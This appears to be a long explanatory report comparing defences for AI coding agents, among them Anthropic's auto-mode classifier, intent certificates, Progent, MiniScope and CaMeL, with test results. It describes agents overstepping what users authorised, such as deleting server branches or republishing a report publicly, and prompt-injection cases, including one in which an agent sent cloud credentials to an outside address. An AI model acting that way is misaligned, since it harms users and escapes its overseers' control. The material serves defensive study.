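Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes about how much an action will affect and *overeager actions*, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In Anthropic's internal incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster and another tried to alter the structure of a live database, though the user had intended neither action.

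An action in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. *Standing rules.* Tools that only read or search files run at once, as does anything the user has narrowly allowed, such as one test command. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Rules that forbid an action stay in force.
2. *Edits inside the project.* The agent may change most files in the project folder without review, because the programmer can inspect those changes later through version control.
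3. *Quick filter.* Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. *Reasoned review.* If the quick filter flags the action, the classifier goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. *After a block.* The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way round the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

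The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's words from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved a deletion earlier. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address. If the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the attempted upload without the file, and nothing in the user's messages supports the upload. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

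The classifier missed more overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested, because its input didn't include those requests.

The central instruction is that the user's messages establish what she has authorised, and everything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until she says otherwise. This makes auto mode a decision-level check, because it can reject an action that the agent's credentials allow and that would serve the user's goal.

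Companies as well as users have authority in this design. A company can tell the classifier which servers and code repositories to trust and add forbidden actions. Since August, some forbidden actions have been *hard denies*, which the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. By default, these include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

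### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist on the programmer's machine, on the team's server or both. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

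An operation-level check would have allowed this deletion if the programmer's account could delete branches on the server, but auto mode blocks it. She authorised some tidying, but the agent chose the server over her own machine, decided which branch names counted as old, and chose to delete them all at once. She may have meant only her local copies, and she could not easily have reversed the deletion. If she had named the branches and said they were on the server, her request would have covered the deletion.

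Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent chose which job to delete, and it could have belonged to a colleague. The ambiguity is the same as with the two Alices in the company directory, but here the action is irreversible.

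The second request also shows the drawback of withholding tool results from the classifier. If the user never mentioned a job's identifier, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in the cluster's list or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier. The default rules do let an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session.

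Agents also overstep when part of their plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the upload, and Claude asked the user what to do. The assistant in the earlier example faces the same choice between trying another route and asking the user when its email to Alice bounces.

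### When one agent hands work to another

Claude Code can start other agents, called *subagents*, to do parts of a job. This is a problem for a check that relies on the user's messages, because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. If the main agent decided by itself to delete branches on the server and gave that task to a subagent, the subagent's record would look as if a user had asked for the deletion.

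The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison. It then checks each of the subagent's actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because a page it read may have hijacked it.

This last review is weaker than the others because, if it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a security warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report. The main agent then has to act sensibly on the warning, although the classifier still checks any commands the agent issues next.

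### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release. The share of harmless actions it blocks measures the inconvenience to users, and the share of dangerous actions it allows measures the remaining risk.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | With reasoned review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
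| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned review removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the quick filter had caught. Anthropic chose this tradeoff. It could have missed fewer dangerous actions, but it would then have blocked about one harmless action in twelve.

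Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, and so small a sample leaves a wide range of possible rates. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 9% to 30%.

The classifier's true miss rate on actions like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one in eleven to three in ten.

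The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from how the test set was built and used. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also used this test set while tuning the quick filter and deciding what the classifier should receive, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The August announcement reports other tests but does not update this figure.

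### Related consent and consent to this action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger. Its mistake was to conclude that the user had consented.

One user had said "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. A programmer might tidy a pull request that way, but the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Salerno and colleagues warn permission designers against the same inference, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference.

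A new rule cannot easily fix this. Every request leaves some details unsaid, so a check that required the user to mention each one would block ordinary work. A check that accepts implied consent must determine how far that consent extends, and the classifier has only a few sentences to judge from. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

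Under the rules in the November documentation, a user's explicit approval clears a block only if it names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

Users can also prohibit actions in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent cannot lift the ban by judging that some condition has been met. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when a long session fills the model's memory and the software condenses earlier messages. Anthropic advises users to write a fixed deny rule for any ban that must hold.

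Other designs rely less on inferring consent from a conversation. They either set the agent's limits before it starts or tie an approval to exact content.

### Vague requests and hidden effects

The 17% figure comes from overeager actions in ordinary work at Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its 128 prompts covered server and deployment tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

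More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say that their workload differs from Anthropic's and that their results do not contradict its figure, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. Still, errors this large in both directions suggest that the classifier could not distinguish the two kinds of action, so making it stricter would not have been enough.

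A different failure occurs when the user authorises a command that does more than anyone expects. In one test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the user asks the agent to run "make migrate", which should update a database but in this workspace also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which was correct on the question of consent because the user had named it. However, nobody had authorised deleting the tables, and the command's text did not mention them.

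Caper, an alternative to this classifier, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records what changed and gives that record to a model, which compares it with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise Caper restores the workspace and gives the agent the reason. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on a general benchmark. On tasks with harm hidden inside a script or tool, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

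Wu and colleagues used a Chinese open-weight model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these are not error rates for the product Anthropic ships. They also built the hidden-harm tasks themselves. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent message. But the comparison kept the agent and the approving model the same, so it is good evidence that the classifier lacked information about effects, which a human reading the same prompt would also lack.

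### Real sessions, prompt injection and Codex

The August announcement added evidence from real use. Anthropic took May and June sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

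These results agree with the tester study and avoid its artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the comparison changes even if the real rate of harm stays the same.

Anthropic also had outside companies attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half the attacks it had previously missed in a set withheld from Anthropic, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

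Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, and 19.03% of the time without it.

Most of the gap between the two products seems to come from the models. With auto mode off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

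Auto-review also differs in which actions it checks. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond it, such as using the network or writing outside the project. It would not catch an agent deleting the wrong file inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.

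The reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this includes relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer could therefore find out where a job's identifier came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text and the agent's justifications. If a user overrules a refusal, her approval covers one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again, so the approval isn't mistakenly extended to a later action.

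OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, compared with about 83% for Anthropic's classifier. These figures do not show which is better, because OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones, and Anthropic's sample of 52 actions is too small to rule out a true rate of 90.3%.

### Other Claude apps and fixed limits

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change brings auto mode to many people who don't write software. Automatic approval is already the default in the newer side panel of the browser extension. A user who switches to manual approval there gets a prompt for each action instead of a plan to approve at the start.

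One reasonable argument for the change is that someone who cannot read a shell command gains little from a prompt that displays one. But the safety data in the August announcement covers only Claude Code. Mistakes in office tasks harm different people and are harder to undo, since nobody can recall an email the way they can restore a file from version control. Anthropic's guide to the extension advises users to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

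Outside researchers have bypassed the classifier. Anthropic replies that it is a best-effort check, not a security boundary, and that such a boundary has to come from operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic.

An internal exercise in February, before auto mode existed, shows why a check based on the user's intent needs such a boundary. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would have found nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user. The company had not authorised the disclosure, but only a block on the network or on access to the credentials would have prevented it. The hard denies added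 later address the same gap in the classifier.

Companies that use auto mode add their own fixed limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid the most dangerous commands. An engineer at Gusto, a business-software company, checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a platform manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Under that rule, the classifier's approval alone would not be enough for the assistant to send Alice her summary, even though the user had named her as the recipient.

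## Intent certificates: limits derived from the user's request

Claude Code uses a classifier to assess consent when the agent acts. Another approach is to turn the user's request into written limits before the agent starts, then use ordinary software to check each action against them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls these limits an *intent certificate*.

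A certificate narrows the assistant's standing permissions for a single request. If a company lets its assistant read and export records, but a user asks only for a summary, the certificate removes the export permission for that request.

### From a sentence to a certificate

The certificates work inside a *gateway*, a server between the agent and the company's data and tools. Zhu and Wang added them to OpenPort, a gateway they had designed earlier with colleagues. OpenPort already checks the agent's standing permissions and, by default, holds changes to data as drafts for a person to review.

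A request goes through five steps:

1. *Read the request.* The gateway uses only the message that the logged-in user typed. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies can help the agent plan, but they cannot add anything to the certificate.
2. *Derive the certificate.* Fixed rules, a language model or a mix of both sort the request into kinds of action, such as read, summarise, create, delete or export. They also extract limits, such as which records, which dates or how much money.
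3. *Compute a session policy.* The gateway combines the certificate with the assistant's standing permissions. An action has to satisfy both, so a certificate can remove permissions but never add one.
4. *Hide tools.* The agent receives a list of only those tools that the session policy allows. For a summary, the list omits the export tool.
5. *Check each call.* The gateway compares the kind of action, the values the agent filled in and the predicted effect with the certificate. If the call does not fit, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. If it fits, the gateway runs it, saves it as a draft or asks for confirmation, depending on the risk.

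Hiding tools helps because agents often choose more powerful ones than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models did so more than 30% of the time. But hiding tools cannot control how the agent uses the ones that remain. If a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, the agent needs the tool that creates entries and could fill in 2,350 instead, an error that only the fifth step would catch.

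### A certificate for the report to Alice

The example certificate below applies Zhu and Wang's fields to the earlier request to prepare a report from the approved records and send the summary to Alice.

| Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Request | A fingerprint of the user's exact message |
| Valid for | This user, this assistant, this session |
| Allowed kinds of action | Read, summarise, send on the user's behalf |
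| Forbidden kinds of action | Update, delete, export, change settings |
| Resources | Records labelled "approved" |
| Effects | One message, to Alice's address in the company directory, with one attachment |
| Confidence | 0.86 |
| Most the gateway may do without asking | Read and summarise; the user confirms before anything is sent |
| Expires | After five minutes, or once the message has gone |

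Suppose the agent then proposes three calls:

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Alice's directory address | Passes, then waits for the user to confirm | The kind of action, recipient and number of messages all fit |
| Upload the full customer dataset to the hosted service | Fails | Exporting is forbidden, and the dataset includes records outside the limits |
| Send the summary to Alice and Bob | Fails | Sending is allowed, but Bob is not a permitted recipient |

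The assistant's role permits all three calls. The agent should not normally make the second, because the gateway has hidden the upload tool, but the gateway still checks in case the agent calls the tool by name.

Some of these limits do not come from the user's message. She never ruled out the hosted service. The upload fails because Zhu and Wang's fixed rules forbid exports whenever the request is to summarise. This is a sensible default, but the gateway's operator authorises it, not the user.

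The name "Alice" also has to be converted to an address. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a blog post from a company that sells login and authorisation services, describes the same problem with chat channels, where a user asks for "the design channel" but the permission must contain the channel's identifier. If the lookup fails, Auth0 recommends refusing and asking the user to be more specific, because falling back on a broad permission would defeat the purpose. The gateway should also refuse and ask when the directory lists two Alices.

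The certificate is weakest on content, because the summary does not exist when the gateway issues it. An agent that attached the full report instead would still comply, because it would be sending one attachment to Alice. Zhu and Wang's approach to multi-step tasks would help. When a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them to her and delete the one she approves, Zhu and Wang issue one certificate for the search and, once she has chosen, another for the deletion. The assistant could likewise get permission to send only after the user has seen the summary.

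### What the gateway can guarantee

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate cannot give the agent more than it already had. If V(a) is the set of tools that the standing permissions allow assistant *a*, and V(a, u) is the set it receives for request *u*, then

V(a, u) ⊆ V(a).

This holds no matter how badly the certificate is written, because the gateway only removes tools from the first set. But if the certificate mistakenly allowed exports, the gateway would not stop the hosted plan, because the analyst role includes the upload.

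Keeping the agent within the *request* takes more. For a tool *t*, filled in with values *x* and with predicted effect *e*, the gateway requires

K(t) ⊆ I⁺, K(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅, R(x) = 1 and E(e) = 1.

K(t) is the set of kinds of action the tool performs. I⁺ and I⁻ are the kinds that the certificate allows and forbids, and R and E are its tests on resources and effects. A call that passes is guaranteed to stay within the request only if the certificate is at least as strict as a correct reading of the request and the real effect is no greater than the predicted one. The agent must also be unable to bypass the gateway, for example with a separate mail password.

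Zhu and Wang state these conditions as assumptions, so the proof covers only the part of the system that ordinary software handles. How the system interprets the user's request still has to be tested.

### Tests on simulated tasks

Every task and record in the evaluation was synthetic, and Zhu and Wang wrote the correct certificates used for scoring. Their largest set had 176 tasks, of which 102 were ordinary requests and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. The test on this set used no language model. The baseline was OpenPort without certificates.

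The main measure counted a failure if the agent could see a high-risk tool it did not need, or if the gateway accepted an action the request did not justify. The failure rate fell from 100% to zero with correct certificates. OpenPort alone had also carried out no unsafe actions, so the improvement came from hiding tools and rejecting unjustified drafts. The result confirms that the gateway enforces a correct certificate.

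A smaller test compared the parts of the design on seven attacks or ambiguous requests. Instructions in the prompt stopped none of the unsafe actions, hiding tools stopped all but two, and checking each call stopped every one.

Zhu and Wang then asked three open-weight models to write certificates for 55 requests. The models identified the right kinds of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resources in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, scored highest on both but marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. The gateway overrides that mark for high-risk tools but has no comparable way to restore a missing record number.

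In the full test, the same models wrote the certificates and chose the actions. Each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials:

| | Attacks or ambiguous requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 198 | 108 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | n/a |
| Unsafe drafts accepted | 40 | n/a |
| Tasks completed | n/a | 0 |
| Legitimate drafts awaiting review | n/a | 36 |

The system took no unsafe actions, but this is weak evidence of safety because it also completed no ordinary tasks. In 67 of the 108 ordinary trials, the agent produced a malformed call. Zhu and Wang also did not run these models on OpenPort alone. OpenPort already holds changes as drafts, so the results do not show how much the certificates contributed.

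In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent raised an amount beyond what the user had asked for, and the certificate's limit was too weak or missing. At least 15 of those certificates contained no usable limit. In the other 16 drafts, a misleading tool description led the agent to propose something that looked like an ordinary new entry. A person still had to catch all 40.

Zhu and Wang rescored the same trials with a stricter check on limits. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 legitimate ones. They wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might do worse on new attacks. All three models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably extract limits more accurately, though no model can extract a limit that the user never stated.

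### Conseca, Progent and MiniScope

Three related designs also set limits for each task, but they derive them from different information.

| Design | What it derives | From what | What happens if the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent certificates | Kinds of action, with limits | The user's message | The gateway refuses, asks or issues a new certificate |
| Conseca | Rules for each tool, with reasons | The request and context the developer trusts | It refuses and gives the agent the reason |
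| Progent | Rules on tool calls and their values | The request, then the results of the work | Someone approves the wider rules |
| MiniScope | The smallest set of existing permissions | The agent's proposed plan | The user grants the additional permissions |

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents **Conseca**. A language model at Google writes the policy from the user's request and from facts that the developer considers safe from attackers, such as folder names and colleagues' email addresses. The model never reads the emails themselves. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed sending only from the user's account, to work addresses and with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbade deletion. Each rule came with a plain-language reason so that a person could review it.

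Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks of their own. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed ban on deletion, 12.0 with Conseca and none under a ban on all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The result is promising, but the test was small and used only one planted message.

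**Progent** can change its rules during the work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write an initial policy from the request and propose updates as tool results arrive. A *solver*, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

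A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update would allow at least one new call, so it needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink, even if hostile text has fooled the model that proposes the updates.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates.

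**MiniScope** does not ask a model to choose permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the permissions that services such as Gmail already define for outside apps under OAuth, a standard for letting one app act in another. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it selects permission *v* and 0 if it does not, and the selected permissions must cover every call in the plan. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows. The user then approves any permission she has not already granted, once, for the session or permanently.

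The test used synthetic requests based on ten real applications. When Zhu and colleagues gave commercial language models the same plans and asked them to choose permissions, the models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time. Open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope also identified six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, but its advertised functions required only 32. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

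MiniScope's precision depends on the permissions that services offer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. Once the user lets the assistant send mail, MiniScope would not stop it from sending Bob an extra copy. The smallest set of permissions may not be the least harmful, because MiniScope's formula gives a permission to delete a file the same weight as a permission to read one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its answer is unique.

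### When the limits themselves are wrong

In all of these designs except MiniScope, a language model usually turns the request into limits. This moves the possible error from the action to the limits, which helps because the model can write them before it reads any hostile text, and a person can inspect them before the agent acts. But if the limits contain a mistake, the software reliably enforces it on every later action.

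One rule in Conseca's sample policy is meant to restrict replies to work addresses. As printed, it checks whether the company's domain appears anywhere in the address, so it would also accept an outside address whose domain begins with the company's name. The plain-language reason beside the rule is correct, so a user who read only the reason would approve the rule.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making the model more cautious might remove some of the excess permissions, but it would not add the missing ones.

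MiniScope avoids this translation by working from a plan, but the agent writes the plan. If that plan uses the hosted service for Alice's report, the user has to realise for herself that a local analysis would be enough.

#### Vague requests

Auth0, which sells software for enforcing such limits, says that nobody has solved the problem of working out from a user's request which tools she meant to authorise. Its example is "schedule a meeting". The user might want only a calendar invitation, or she might also expect the agent to check people's availability, book a room and post a message to the team.

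Zhu and Wang propose letting the agent do less when the user's intent is less certain. At low confidence the gateway asks the user to clarify, at medium confidence it prepares a draft, and it acts immediately only when confidence is high and risk is low. This works if the model recognises that a request is vague, but not if it confidently picks the wrong reading, such as by taking "clean up old branches" to mean the branches on the server.

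Asking more questions also burdens users. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such systems should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. By that standard, Zhu and Wang's prototype is far from practical, because it completed none of the ordinary requests in the full test.

#### Goals that change midway

A user who has asked for a meeting may then ask the agent to send the agenda. Auth0 says that narrow limits interrupt legitimate work and require constant reauthorisation, while limits broad enough for every likely follow-up recreate the excess permissions they were meant to remove.

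Zhu and Wang make certificates expire after a set time, a number of turns or a completed action. The gateway can then derive a new certificate from the user's latest message. The new certificate may be broader than the old one, but it can't exceed the assistant's standing permissions. That seems right when the user herself has changed the goal, since she is entitled to ask for more. If she is away from her computer, Auth0 suggests sending an approval request to her phone and having the agent wait.

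#### Needs discovered during the work

Limits are hardest to derive when the details of a request are in material the agent has not yet read. Tsai and Bagdasarian's example is "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Conseca cannot determine which actions to allow without reading the email, but reading it would expose the policy-writing model to anything an attacker had put there. They call this one of the design's fundamental limitations.

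One response is to accept the restriction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which sets an upper limit on a coding agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool results. Any subagents receive their permissions from within that limit. Neither hostile text nor a legitimate discovery made during the task can raise it.

Progent allows the model to widen the policy, subject to approval. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. One task is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. Another email then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which leads to a second proposal. Both proposals would widen the policy, apparently because of a request in an email. The solver can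 identify this widening, but someone has to decide which proposal the user would want.

In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval bypasses the solver's guarantee, so the 1.0% attack success rate depends on the policy-writing model resisting most attacks. No attacks succeeded when a human reviewed the initial policy and each widening, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would always reject a malicious recipient. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

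Progent reduces the number of these decisions. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which would leave a reviewer more time for each. The figure is probably low partly because the setup allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

Zhou and Zhang propose limited exploration, which would let the agent read the manager's email before it requests permission to act on it. They also suggest that a user could authorise some adaptation in advance. She might let the agent follow her manager's task list, but only for a fixed set of actions, such as booking rooms and drafting replies. The agent could then choose among those actions based on the manager's email, but the email could not add new ones. The system would have to track where each piece of text came from to distinguish instructions in the manager's list from those in other messages in the same inbox.

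## CaMeL: keeping outside text from choosing actions

Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on *information-flow control*, which tracks where data came from and where it may go. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label when a program copies or combines the data, and checks the label before the data reaches somewhere sensitive, such as an outgoing email. In agents, this method can enforce the distinction Zhou and Zhang draw between informing a decision and authorising it.

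Permissions alone cannot enforce that distinction, because the agent needs to read both the directory that lists Alice's address and the records that may contain "also copy Bob". Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may have permission to read an inbox even though an attacker may have written some of the text in it. They recommend keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where content came from, and checking both at every tool call.

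Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built an agent called CaMeL this way and presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### A program written before the agent reads anything

An ordinary agent reads a tool's result and then picks its next action, so hostile text in the result can change what it does. CaMeL picks the actions first. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

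1. *Plan.* A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. It never receives the tools' results.
2. *Run.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable.
3. *Read.* Where the task involves understanding outside text, the program passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable.
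4. *Track.* The interpreter records which sources each value depends on and who may read it.
5. *Check.* Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the inputs and their recorded sources, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, these policies are themselves small Python functions.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and CaMeL added the tracking and the policies. Claude Code's auto mode hides tool results from the model that reviews actions, and CaMeL also hides them from the model that chooses actions.

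### "Also copy Bob"

For the report to Alice, the planning model might write:

```
records = read_records(label="approved")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these records", records)
address = look_up_in_directory("Alice")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

Suppose one of the records contains the line "also copy Bob". The planning model never receives that line. The quarantined model does and may well follow it, but it can only return text, so the worst outcome is a strange summary. The program has only one call that sends mail, with one recipient, so Bob doesn't receive a copy.

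Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

The property is not enough if the user asks the assistant to send the summary "to the contact named in the records". The program would then get the address from the quarantined model, and an attacker who had edited a record could supply Bob's. The program would run exactly as written and send the summary to the wrong person. Preventing this requires a policy, such as one that allows only recipients from the user or the directory. The interpreter could enforce it because it has recorded that the address came from a document. Another policy could block sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

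The planning model writes the program before any tool has returned results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format. CaMeL adds these formats to the tool descriptions. The program also has to include checks for what might go wrong. If the directory returns two Alices, the program will stop and ask the user only if the planning model wrote a check for that case.

### What AgentDojo measures

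Most tests of CaMeL and related systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test Progent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with goals in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

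The benchmark measures how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are now a weak test of defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no added defence, resisted all 949 attacks in an adapted version of the benchmark. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation for this reason, and because the benchmark's tasks usually end soon after the agent reads the hostile text. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the model more than the defence around it. The number of ordinary tasks an agent can still complete is a better measure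 of how much a defence limits it.

AgentDojo also tests only for attacks. If an agent tried to be helpful by sending the summary to an extra colleague when no attacker was present, the benchmark would at most count this as a failed task.

### CaMeL's results with and without policies

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. Each model attempted 16 tasks three times. Some attack runs did not finish, so the last column counts only completed ones.

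| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

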